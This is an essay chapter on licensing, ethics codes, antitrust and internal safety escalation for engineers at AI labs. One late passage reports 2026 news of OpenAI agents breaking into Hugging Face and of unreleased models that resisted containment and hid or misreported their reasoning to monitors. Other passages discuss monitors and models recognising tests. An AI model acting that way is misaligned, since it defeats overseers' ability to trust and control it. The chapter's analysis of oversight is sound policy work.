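Medicine has a long history of defining good practice and correcting it after scandals. The American Medical Association adopted its first code in 1847, and the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the atrocities of Nazi doctors. AI developers come from many disciplines with different habits. Mittelstadt finds the ACM and IEEE codes short and theoretical compared with medicine's.

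Hospitals use tested methods to turn principles into decisions, including ethics committees, review boards and a body of precedents. AI developers mostly have to work out for themselves what a word like "fairness" requires, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Methods for building values into a design exist, but researchers have mainly tried them in universities, where cost and speed matter less.

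Finally, a negligent doctor can lose her licence or face a malpractice claim, while ACM and IEEE can do little more than expel a member. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies and found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour, but that codes had an effect when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. He also cites the ACM experiment as showing little effect on developers' day-to-day decisions, but the experiment used a questionnaire, which can't establish that.

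The claim about common aims is the most doubtful of the four, because hospitals also have to make money. Mittelstadt replies that this similarity is superficial, since strict regulation stops hospitals from putting profit before patients' welfare. But if regulation is what protects patients, legal accountability probably matters more than the other three differences.

Mittelstadt recommends licensing the developers of high-risk AI, starting with systems such as police facial recognition. He also warns that professional ethics can shift attention from unethical companies to unethical individuals, because employers will always constrain what developers can do.

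### Whom the codes address

*Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?* (Washington and Kuo, 2020) compared five codes from companies, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, with ten from professional associations and similar groups. The two sets were about the same total length, but words such as "consumer", "customer" and "client" appeared 122 times in the company codes and 27 times in the others. This suggests that companies tend to treat their customers as if they were the public, although the data broker Acxiom used "consumer" far more than anyone else.

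The difference matters for AI labs because many of the people a model could harm are not customers. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients never agreed to the lab's terms of service. Washington and Kuo also drew on interviews with 30 community organisers, several of whom felt that large platforms did not protect the people most exposed to harassment, even though those people were users too.

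Washington and Kuo found the codes vague about who should do what. Google, for instance, promises in its principles that "we will test" but doesn't identify who is responsible. Some of the advice was clearly meant for consultants who could turn down a client, yet many technologists work for an organisation that has the final say. Washington and Kuo recommend that associations take a position on how employment affects a technologist's power to act. The ACM and IEEE codes still do not cover what an engineer should do if her manager reassigns work she has refused.

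### A code as an agreement among colleagues

In *Thinking Like an Engineer*, the philosopher Michael Davis argues that a code is central to judging engineers' conduct and to understanding engineering as a profession. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) calls a code a "contract between professionals". On this account, engineers want to build safe and useful things, but an engineer who insists on safety may lose work to one who does not. A code protects her by making other engineers likely to insist on safety too.

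Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that without such a code, an engineer could object to a dangerous design only as a private person. Her employer could treat her scruples as a defect, like a tendency to make mistakes, and replace her with someone who did not share them. With a code, she can object as an engineer and expect her replacement to raise the same objection.

They apply this argument to Robert Lund's change of mind before the Challenger launch. Lund could explain how approving the launch served Thiokol and himself, but he could not accept that excuse from engineers in general, because a code that allowed it would protect nobody. By approving the launch, he let down the engineers whose past refusals had made it possible for him to say no.

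Many engineers have never signed a contract to follow the code, but Davis holds that they commit themselves to it when they claim to be engineers, much as the law sometimes imposes an obligation on someone who has accepted a benefit. It is unclear how many people in AI labs this covers. OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their employees "members of technical staff", and a research scientist with a degree in physics may never have claimed to be an engineer.

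The ACM experiment does not really test this theory, because its participants read the code by themselves and had no reason to think their colleagues would act on it. A better test would be to ask engineers at a lab what they expect a colleague to do if a manager tells them both to approve a run that one of them thinks is unsafe.

The theory also has a condition that AI labs may not meet. Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that a code engineers do not generally follow is a "dead letter" and gives nobody a professional reason to follow it. In the experiment, only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that ACM had a code. This does not prove that ACM's code is a dead letter, because engineers can follow a shared practice without knowing that it is written down. But it is hard to rely on colleagues to keep an agreement that most of them have not heard of.

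### How a licence changes the arithmetic

Suppose a lab needs one qualified engineer to approve a risky training run, and each engineer it asks would refuse with probability 0.8, whatever the others do. The lab will need to ask 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 engineers on average to find one who agrees, so the run can go ahead even though most engineers would refuse to approve it. The chance that ten engineers in a row refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

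A lab can often get a system approved even when few of its engineers are qualified to approve it. If only six understand the system well enough, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all six refuse is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the lab gets its approval nearly three times out of four.

Stronger consciences among engineers do little to stop a lab unless nearly all of them would refuse. If each engineer independently refuses a task with probability *r*, the lab must ask an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) engineers before one agrees. Raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 increases that average from five to ten, which slows the lab but doesn't stop it. Raising *r* to 0.99 increases the average to a hundred.

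A mandatory licence is meant to deter the minority of engineers who would otherwise agree to approve an unsafe run. If the law requires a licensed engineer's approval, and she can lose her licence for approving an unsafe run, she has a reason to refuse even if she has no moral objection. The lab cannot get round this by hiring someone else, because the replacement would face the same risk. In-house lawyers have this advantage over engineers at AI labs.

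The calculation assumes that engineers decide independently. In practice, one refusal may encourage other engineers to refuse, or frighten them if the person who refused loses her job. The lab also faces some delay and gossip each time it asks an engineer.

How well licensing works also depends on how precise the rule is. Suppose the rule requires "adequate" monitoring, and each licensed engineer has an 80% chance of judging a particular system inadequate. The lab would again have to ask five engineers on average to get an approval, this time to find one who interprets the rule leniently rather than one willing to break it. Polluting plants in Gujarat similarly shopped around among certified auditors. A rule requiring the monitor to check at least one action in ten would leave far less room for lenient interpretation.

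### Why American software engineers have no licence

Wyoming passed the first American engineering licence law in 1907, after its state engineer found that untrained people were signing maps for irrigation projects. Other states followed, but most exempted engineers in industry, as California does. Defenders of this industrial exemption usually argue that a company is responsible for its products and has its own staff to check them, whereas a homeowner who hires an engineer has no such protection. Luegenbiehl and Davis note that most engineers have no licence.

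States can narrow the exemption when it fails. In September 2018, excessive gas pressure caused fires and explosions in homes across the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, killing one person. The gas company's plans for replacing a main did not account for the sensors that controlled the pressure. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the plans had not required a licensed engineer's approval, and urged the state to end the exemption for this work. Massachusetts did so within months. Requiring that approval might not have prevented the accident, but the law now holds an identifiable engineer responsible for such plans.

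In the 1990s ACM and the IEEE Computer Society worked together to make software engineering a profession, and this work produced their 1999 code of ethics. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998. ACM's council declared the following year that it opposed licensing, and in 2000 ACM withdrew from the joint work because that work had become too closely tied to licensing.

ACM argued that a licence was premature because nobody yet knew how to test whether someone could write reliable software, so a licence might give the public false confidence. It also objected that the existing route to an engineering licence began with an examination covering subjects such as chemistry and mechanics, which most programmers never use. These objections were reasonable for the licence on offer at the time, but they are weaker against a licence for a narrow, measurable task, such as approving a test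 of a monitoring system.

The IEEE Computer Society continued to support licensing, and in 2013 NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, introduced a software engineering exam. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings. NCEES announced in 2018 that it would discontinue the exam and gave it for the last time in April 2019.

Most software engineers did not need the licence, their employers did not ask for it, and many of those employers were exempt. The episode shows that few people will sit a difficult examination for a permission they do not need, but it does not show that licensing cannot work for software. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a lab could not start a training run without a licensed engineer's approval.

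### The proposals for AI engineers

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, describe a developer who works for a company that wants profit, in a society that wants ethical AI. She wants to build ethical AI too, but cares more about keeping her job. They call this a social dilemma because everyone would be better off if all developers refused unethical work, but any developer who refuses alone suffers for it. Their example is a hiring tool that discriminates against minorities and would perform worse if the discrimination were fixed.

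One proposal is a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium-risk or high-risk AI. National organisations would keep registers of developers and maintain the code, and a developer could lose the licence for unethical work. An employer would then have little reason to replace someone who refused to do such work, because any replacement would be bound by the same code. Another argument for the licence is that it would free companies from a dilemma of their own, since no company could gain an advantage from unethical work if it could not find anyone to do it.

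This applies the replacement argument to a whole industry, and it has the same weakness. It works if developers agree on what counts as unethical and if companies cannot move the work to a country that doesn't require the licence. Strümke and colleagues accept that nobody can run a controlled trial of such a reform and that codes may have less influence than they hope.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma proposes a similarly broad licence for engineers who build commercial AI products in the United States. They would have to complete some standardised training, show competence, and follow mandatory technical and ethical standards, which the profession would develop for each field of use. An engineer who fell below the minimum standard of care could lose her livelihood, and a basic error in a life-or-death system would count as malpractice.

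Her main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced in 2020 to help hospitals diagnose and treat COVID-19. One review of 62 models for reading chest images found none fit for clinical use. The makers of another tool built, tested and deployed it within four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how researchers had trained and tested such tools. Professional training and standards ought to reduce errors of this kind. However, a licence that covered only commercial products could miss tools that university researchers built and gave to hospitals.

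Sharma also responds to the legal scholar Bryan Choi, who doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care, because the field is young and has not agreed on its methods. She sees these as reasons to create a profession, since its institutions would push engineers to agree. Both may be right, because a court needs an existing standard to judge a case already before it, while a new profession can spend years writing one.

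NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023), in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, propose licensing far fewer people, through a new statutory profession provisionally called AI Architect. Most programmers would need no licence, but certain AI systems could not proceed without an AI Architect's approval at set points in development and deployment. The architect would check that the team had examined its data properly and followed good practice. The architect would also approve the company's explanations of how the model reached its decisions, so that the company could not slant them in its own favour.

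A licensed AI engineer's professional duties would by law take priority over her duties as an employee. If a company dismissed her for carrying them out, she could claim wrongful dismissal. If she failed in those duties, a regulatory body could discipline her and, usually through a court, remove her from the register. People harmed by a system she worked on could separately sue her for negligence, and she would carry professional indemnity insurance to pay them. NiFhaolain and colleagues found that 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions require this insurance, and all 69 involve risks to people's health, safety or rights.

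A government could start creating demand for AI Architects by requiring one for every AI system it buys. This seems the most practical part of the plan, because a government can set conditions on its own purchases without first regulating the whole industry. But the requirement would reach AI labs only through products they sell to the state, so it would not cover internal training runs.

The AI Architect would be in a stronger position than the Boeing engineers who approved designs on the regulator's behalf, because an outside body would control her right to practise. But a lab that was banned from dismissing her could still give her dull work or a small bonus.

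NSPE has no comparable scheme for AI labs, but its general position would lead it toward one. It opposes the industrial exemption and holds that anyone in responsible charge of engineering work that affects the public should have a licence. It has also called for licensed engineers to take part in developing and testing self-driving vehicles. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain work and status from such rules, so its support needs more scrutiny than an outsider's, though this interest does not make its safety argument wrong.

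### Who would need the licence

Critics of licensing often ask who would count as an AI engineer. A frontier model may depend on chip specialists, physicists, data contractors and people who write instructions for human raters. Strümke and colleagues, who quote other researchers calling the question "a perfect definitional storm", argue that the profession must settle it, because companies could otherwise avoid the licence by saying their employees are not AI developers.

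Canada's experience suggests that protecting a job title is a poor way to decide who needs a licence. NiFhaolain and colleagues reported in 2023 that every province and territory reserved the title of software engineer for licensed engineers, and that the national body of engineering regulators had found software engineering hard to regulate because it overlapped with software development. Technology companies in Alberta complained that the rule made recruiting harder. A court there ruled against the regulator later in 2023, and the province then opened the title to people without a licence.

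NiFhaolain and colleagues largely avoid this problem by regulating an act instead of an occupation. A law requiring a licensed person to approve any training run above a certain size would not have to define an AI engineer. But the person who approves the run has to rely on work by hundreds of others. Mittelstadt points out that no single person may fully understand an AI system, and that a fault can seldom be traced to one team member. A licensed engineer could be blamed for a decision she had little power to examine, so the law would also have to give her access to the evidence and enough staff to check it.

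### Incumbents and the pace of change

Licensing can also protect existing licence holders from competition. Strümke and colleagues worry that large technology companies could fund the organisations that write the code and shape its content. An established lab could easily afford to train and insure licensed staff, while a start-up might struggle, so licensing could reduce competition without making the public safer.

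One remedy is to put members of the public on the licensing board and have the state supervise it. American antitrust law already encourages this. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. Ruling on that case in 2015, the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. But state officials who supervise an AI board would need to understand the work, and labs can usually pay people with that knowledge much more than a state can.

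AI methods also change quickly, so a licensing examination could soon be out of date. Strümke and colleagues answer that professional codes adapt faster than legislation, but the record in computing does not support this. ACM left its code unchanged from 1992 to 2018, and fifteen years passed between the first software licences in Texas and the national examination. A better answer would be to examine engineers on skills that last, such as designing a test that could prove them wrong, and to put technical limits in a separate standard that a board could revise every few months.

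### Antitrust law

Engineers who wrote binding rules without statutory authority could face legal trouble. For example, if a professional society forbade its members to train models that lacked certain safeguards, a court might treat the rule as a group boycott, an agreement among competitors not to supply something. American courts condemn some group boycotts automatically, without considering their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

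Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, argued in a 2021 paper on antitrust and AI self-regulation that professional rules have a better chance of being judged case by case. The Supreme Court has sometimes been reluctant to condemn a profession's rules automatically, even when it would have condemned an ordinary business's rules that way. AI developers who organised as a profession might therefore have more room to agree on safety standards than companies that made the same agreement directly.

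A profession can get that hearing and still lose. In 1978, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In 1986 it applied the rule of reason to a group of Indiana dentists who would not send X-rays to insurers, and the dentists lost even though they said they were protecting patients. A society of AI engineers would have a stronger case if it could show that its rule improved the market, for example by giving customers reliable safety information they could not get themselves, and a weaker one if the rule mainly kept wages high or products scarce.

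A licensing statute offers firmer protection from federal antitrust law, which generally allows a restriction on competition when a state has clearly chosen it and supervises how a board applies it. But engineers then share control of their rules with the state, which makes self-regulation more like ordinary regulation.

### When AI models write the code

Licensing assumes that an engineer can answer for her work. That assumption becomes harder to defend as AI models write more of a lab's software. An engineer who approves thousands of lines she has not read exercises little judgement. Licensing everyone who writes code would also achieve little if AI models wrote most of it.

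A licensed engineer may seal a drawing someone else made, but only if she directed the work and checked it closely enough to take responsibility for it. In Case 24-2, NSPE's ethics board applied this principle to an engineer who used AI software to generate design documents and gave them only a cursory review. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep proper control of the work, though it did not object to the use of the tool.

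At an AI lab, a licensed engineer would approve results instead of lines of code. For example, she could take responsibility for the finding that a monitor caught 97 of 100 forbidden actions planted in a trial run, whether a person or an AI model wrote the monitor. She would still need to know that the planted actions resembled real ones and that the model being tested had not recognised the test. If she relied on another AI model to check this, she would also need to know that its checks were reliable, and it is not obvious at what point a licensing board should tell her to stop checking.

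### Auditors instead of engineers

Lawmakers have so far shown more interest in AI auditors than in licensing the engineers who build the models. In 2026 California and Illinois moved towards registering auditors or requiring developers to use them. California's Assembly Bill 1405, as the legislature considered it in 2025, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law. It would also have let the public report an auditor's misconduct to the agency.

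Regulating auditors avoids several of the difficulties with licensing engineers. A legislature can define an audit more easily than it can define an AI engineer, and there are far fewer auditors to register. An auditor also works for a separate organisation, so a lab cannot demote her. Regulating auditors is probably the more realistic choice for a state that wants to act soon.

But registration alone would probably achieve as little as certificates did in Gujarat if labs could still choose the most lenient auditor. A state would also need to assign the auditors, and could pay them from a fee on all large developers.

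An annual audit can find that a lab's monitoring was poor six months ago, but it cannot stop a training run that starts on Monday. If the audit covers internal training runs as well as released models, a lab engineer who doubts the monitoring would gain an outsider with a duty to examine it, but until the auditor arrives she would still have to persuade her manager.

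## Raising a safety objection inside the firm

An engineer uses internal escalation when she tries to persuade her manager of a concern and, if that fails, takes it up to the safety team, executives and board. For the concern to have any effect, someone has to notice the problem, decide that it is hers to raise, put it in terms managers accept, get it to a person with the power to act, and obtain a decision.

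If, for illustration, four in five concerns got through each step, about a third would get through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A perfect reporting line would fix one step and raise the share to 41%, which suggests that a lab could have an excellent hotline and still lose most of its warnings.

The most detailed studies of these steps rely on interviews from 2019 to the early 2020s. They mostly concern bias, privacy and military work at technology companies in general, and they don't name the interviewees' employers. The studies are better evidence of how concerns get lost than of how often this happens at an AI lab today.

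### Noticing a problem

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software practitioners in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They asked whether respondents had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on, and let respondents decide what counted as ethical. The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

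Narrow concerns were easier to resolve than broad ones. One interviewee reported a possible error in a safety simulation for construction cranes. There had been several well-known crane accidents, so his colleagues investigated at once and traced the problem to a data entry mistake. Another worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending. He saw no point in telling the founders, since he would have been asking them to close the company. In an AI lab, the concern that a monitor checks too few actions is more like the crane problem, whereas a researcher who thinks the lab should not train its next model at all is in a position more like that of the payday lender's employee.

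Widder and colleagues recruited through Twitter, programming forums and the Stack Overflow blog, so people with something to complain about were more likely to take part. Their study therefore cannot show how common such concerns are, and it misses anyone who built a harmful system without realizing it was harmful.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked on "responsible AI" at technology companies. A few people outside that work were included for comparison. One of them, a director, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

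Other developers notice problems and keep working. In a survey of 421 developers that researchers in Oslo published in January 2026, over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reported that most would ignore the problem if their job put them in a compromising position. The respondents were not frontier lab staff, and some may have felt regret only after the product was in use. Still, the survey suggests that many concerns get past the first step and disappear later.

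Noticing also depends on what an engineer can see. An intern told Ali and colleagues that he had three different bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Under OpenAI's safety framework, employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the recommendations from the company's Safety Advisory Group, with limits for highly sensitive information. But an engineer can read every result and still miss a danger she has grown used to, as Thiokol's engineers had grown used to damaged O-rings. Someone who joined the lab after it began checking one action in fifty might assume that this was the proper rate.

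### Deciding whose job it is

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, all of whom did some work on the fairness or accountability of AI products. Fourteen did this work alone, and eleven did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One said that people tended to respond to a new topic by asking, "Whose job is this?"

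Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models nearing release. The volunteers had trouble explaining this work in their performance reviews, and some put their promotions at risk. Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, particularly from the press. Some staff learned to use this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

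Large AI labs now employ safety staff, which should make it clearer where to take a concern. But a specialist team can also give everyone else a reason to stop looking for problems. Ali and colleagues heard of product teams that regarded ethics as somebody else's job and tried to hand all of it to the ethics staff, even though the product teams understood the model better.

The lab engineer's monitor could easily fall into such a gap. The research team is responsible for the training run and the safety staff for the monitoring software, but perhaps nobody is responsible for reading alerts at night. Each group could reasonably believe that the other had accepted the risk. The simplest remedy is for the lab to name one person who must accept the risk in writing before the run starts.

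### Putting it in terms managers accept

Engineers who raise ethical concerns often avoid the word "ethics". Ali and colleagues interviewed a woman who told product teams she was there to help them make a better product, because everyone could support that. A machine learning researcher in Widder and colleagues' study worried about software that identifies people from their faces. He told his managers the team was too small to build it, and persuaded them to make something easier, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person.

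This can work well, but it changes the argument. If his managers had found the money for more staff, they would have answered every objection he had raised with them. Similarly, the lab engineer could tell her manager that an incident during training would delay the launch. That invites the manager to weigh the expected delay against the cost of better monitoring, without considering people outside the company.

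Managers also tend to want numbers. One interviewee had interned at a company that made its money from users' attention, where his job was to find proof that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and Ali and colleagues note that the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it. Engineers given tools for measuring fairness asked which score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer.

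Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that this preference for quantified evidence gives AI ethics legitimacy inside companies but pushes aside what people know from experience. This probably affects safety concerns at a lab less than it affects complaints about discrimination, since engineers can count how many planted actions a monitor misses. Measuring whether a model has learned to recognise the test is harder. If the lab treats unmeasured risks as small, the concerns it dismisses may be the most serious ones.

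### Reaching someone who can stop the work

Ali and colleagues found that product teams were mostly agreeable towards ethics staff but put launch dates first. Teams often asked for a review after they had trained a model and shortly before they released it, when a serious change would mean missing the deadline. Senior leaders set those deadlines, partly to beat investors' expectations. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president was willing to let the ethics team get in the way of a launch, because none of them gained anything by it.

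Two of the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed proposed workable solutions that were not adopted. In one case, a manager wanted an app to show where employees were at all times, and the engineer suggested switching tracking off whenever they left the work site. The manager agreed that following people around was wrong but refused to approve the change because it was too much work.

The other engineer was writing software that decided whether properties qualified for insurance. The client wanted to round off their map coordinates, and he realised that this would wrongly deny cover to some people. He had lost belongings in a flood himself. He proposed adding a "maybe" answer for properties near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

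The first manager accepted the concern but would not pay for the fix, which is the more likely outcome at a lab that publicly supports safety. Neither engineer could pause the work while someone more senior considered the problem, so the project continued by default.

Rakova and colleagues suggest changing that default. When they presented their early findings at a machine learning conference, 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI organisation could improve. One recommendation was to let people at several levels veto a project. The participants were a self-selected group with an interest in responsible AI, and nobody tested the idea. A veto would still address the weakness in both engineers' cases, because a manager who wanted to proceed would have to answer the objection first. However, engineers might use it too freely, or managers might take it away from anyone who used it at all.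 A lab might more easily accept a temporary hold that expires after a few days unless a senior reviewer extends it.

### The labs' own reporting channels

An engineer whose manager rejects her objection may be able to use a formal channel. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced a 24-hour Integrity Line through which employees can report concerns anonymously. Its Raising Concerns Policy prohibits dismissal, demotion or other retaliation for speaking up, and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. The version that OpenAI (2024) released that October gave staff a responsibility to speak up about misconduct. OpenAI has since revised the policy, which now describes separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. That separation is useful because an engineer may have a safety concern even when nobody has broken a rule.

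OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after a public dispute about its confidentiality agreements. Insiders said the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before going to regulators, while OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in a newsletter about AI policy, describes the policy as quite general, with little detail on specific protections.

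*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes a similar view of the OpenAI framework that relies on this policy, giving it 25% for "speak-up culture" because it guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. The score seems harsh as a judgement of the company, since OpenAI offers an anonymous line and prohibits retaliation. It is fairer as a judgement of the framework, in which OpenAI promises to investigate reported breaches and take "appropriate and proportional" action if it confirms them.

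Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three internal channels: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. In November 2025 Anthropic still had no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published its rules for the anonymous channel the following month.

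AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that these rules cover only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published at the time. Reports go through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2024 version of that policy, a report about the officer's conduct could go to members of the board. Outside organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seem able to use the channel, which could help an evaluator who finds a problem but doesn't want to lose the lab's goodwill.

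A reporting channel tied to a safety framework covers only breaches of that framework. If the framework does not specify how many actions a monitor must check, checking one in fifty may not be a breach, however dangerous the practice is. The engineer could then post her concern on the general forum, but she would lose the protection of a channel built for anonymous reports.

Less is public about the other large labs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that xAI told the institute it had a whistleblowing policy but did not publish it. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct, covering matters from bribery to harassment, that tell employees how to report misconduct and forbid retaliation. These codes work well enough for an engineer who sees a colleague falsify a test, but they give her little guidance on disputing an honest judgement that a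 test was good enough.

California now sets a minimum for all five companies. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, a large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The company must give the person who reported it monthly updates on its investigation, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report. However, the law covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem outside that role may not qualify. It also sets no deadline for the company's decision.

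### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has a more developed procedure for disagreements among its staff. Under its Management Directive 10.159, an employee who disagrees with an agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". The agency then appoints a panel that was not involved in the original decision, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides. An employee who loses can appeal to a more senior official, usually the agency's executive director for operations.

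The NRC has aimed to decide each case within about four months of accepting it. It prohibits retaliation, and its staff also have the ordinary protections of federal employment. Employees can ask the agency to make the record public when the case is over.

Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the programme in July 2013. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that it could withstand newly assessed earthquake hazards. The NRC rejected his opinion in May 2014 and turned down his appeal that September. The plant kept running throughout. Peck still got a written answer to his technical argument from people who had not made the original decision, and the public could later read both sides.

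The NRC's process differs most from the labs' channels in who reviews the objection. At Anthropic, a report about the framework normally goes to the officer who runs it, who will understand the report quickly but may have approved the practice in question. A lab could easily copy the NRC's panel by letting the engineer nominate one of three reviewers from another team or from an outside evaluator.

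The four-month target would be too slow to help an engineer whose training run lasts three weeks. For documents still in draft, the NRC has a faster procedure called non-concurrence, in which staff record their disagreement and management attaches a written response before the document becomes final. This would suit a lab better, since the engineer could write a page on the monitor's weaknesses and the manager would have to answer it in writing before starting the run.

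The NRC's procedure suits people willing to be identified, because an expert panel needs to question the person who objects. A lab's anonymous line protects people who don't want to be identified, but less than it appears to. If only six people understand the monitor, a detailed report on it more or less identifies its author, and a vague one gives the investigator little to work with.

The NRC also has an easier task than a lab, because it earns nothing from launching a product. Even so, an internal study in 2018 found that some of its staff feared or had experienced reprisals for expressing differing views. A lab that adopted the same procedure would probably have more trouble, since its managers' bonuses and shares may depend on the work going ahead.

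### What it costs to object

Ali and colleagues found that employees who raised concerns largely bore the risk themselves. Companies judged staff by targets such as revenue or user numbers, so delaying a launch to work on a problem could damage a career. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel its product, with no protection if he did. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who says Google fired her in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation.

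Money and immigration status affected what engineers felt able to do. Some of Widder and colleagues' respondents acted because they had savings, no debts or parents who would take them in. Others stayed quiet because they had families to support. One pointed out that many Indian engineers in the United States hold H-1B visas and, if they lose their jobs, have to find another quickly or leave the country. Lab engineers are usually well paid and can usually find new jobs easily, which should help. But they may also hold large amounts of unvested equity, which they would lose by leaving.

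Some harms do not depend on how the employer responds. Interviewees described anxiety, depression and isolation, and one had been so distressed by an assignment that he vomited in the car park before work. A few respondents said that a friendly boss made it harder to object, and one found it easier to challenge his manager when they worked remotely and he cared less about the manager's opinion.

A promise not to retaliate may be difficult to enforce. AIWI explains that an internal policy does not usually create legal rights unless it explicitly grants them, and that most American technology workers are employed at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI adds that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation.

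The 90% figure alone does not show that raising a concern internally is riskier than going outside the firm, because nearly everyone tells their employer first. Suppose 1,000 employees raise concerns, 950 inside the firm and 50 outside it, and 90 of the first group and 10 of the second suffer retaliation. Internal reporters would make up 90% of the retaliation cases, but their risk would be about 9.5%, compared with 20% for those who went outside. The figure does show that employees who keep their concerns inside the firm can still suffer retaliation.

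AIWI says it has evidence that many AI company staff do not know, understand or trust their employer's whistleblowing policy. Employees may also judge a policy by what happens to their colleagues. When OpenAI dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026, for example, other employees would have drawn conclusions about the risk of speaking up, whatever the company's reasons.

### What employees told Axios in 2026

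After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. On 24 November, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely.

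The sources said these models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Staff with direct knowledge of the issue said they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

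OpenAI's spokesperson replied to Mills that stricter safety rules might now slow the release of its models. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the report contained no response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

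The views of staff and executives overlapped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. The sharper disagreement seems to be over whether executives will act on such statements when doing so is expensive.

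With two dozen sources, the report is unlikely to rest on one person's grievance. But the companies employ thousands of people, and some of the sources worked at neither. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Readers cannot tell which sources had seen the test results and which had heard about them from colleagues. Older interview studies also depend on who agrees to talk. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

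It is also unclear whether anyone's objection changed a decision. Both companies delayed training in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive called his company's delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Employees may have persuaded him, or he may have reached the same view without them. The labs could make this easier to judge by publishing how many safety concerns staff raised each year, how long each took to resolve, and how often one stopped or changed a training run. They could do this without naming the people who spoke up.

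## Company safety commitments and who can change them

A safety framework turns part of an engineer's duty into a company rule. The 1999 software engineering code leaves each engineer to work out what would justify a well-founded belief that a system is safe. A company with a framework decides in advance which tests to run, which results count as dangerous, what safeguards they require and who signs off.

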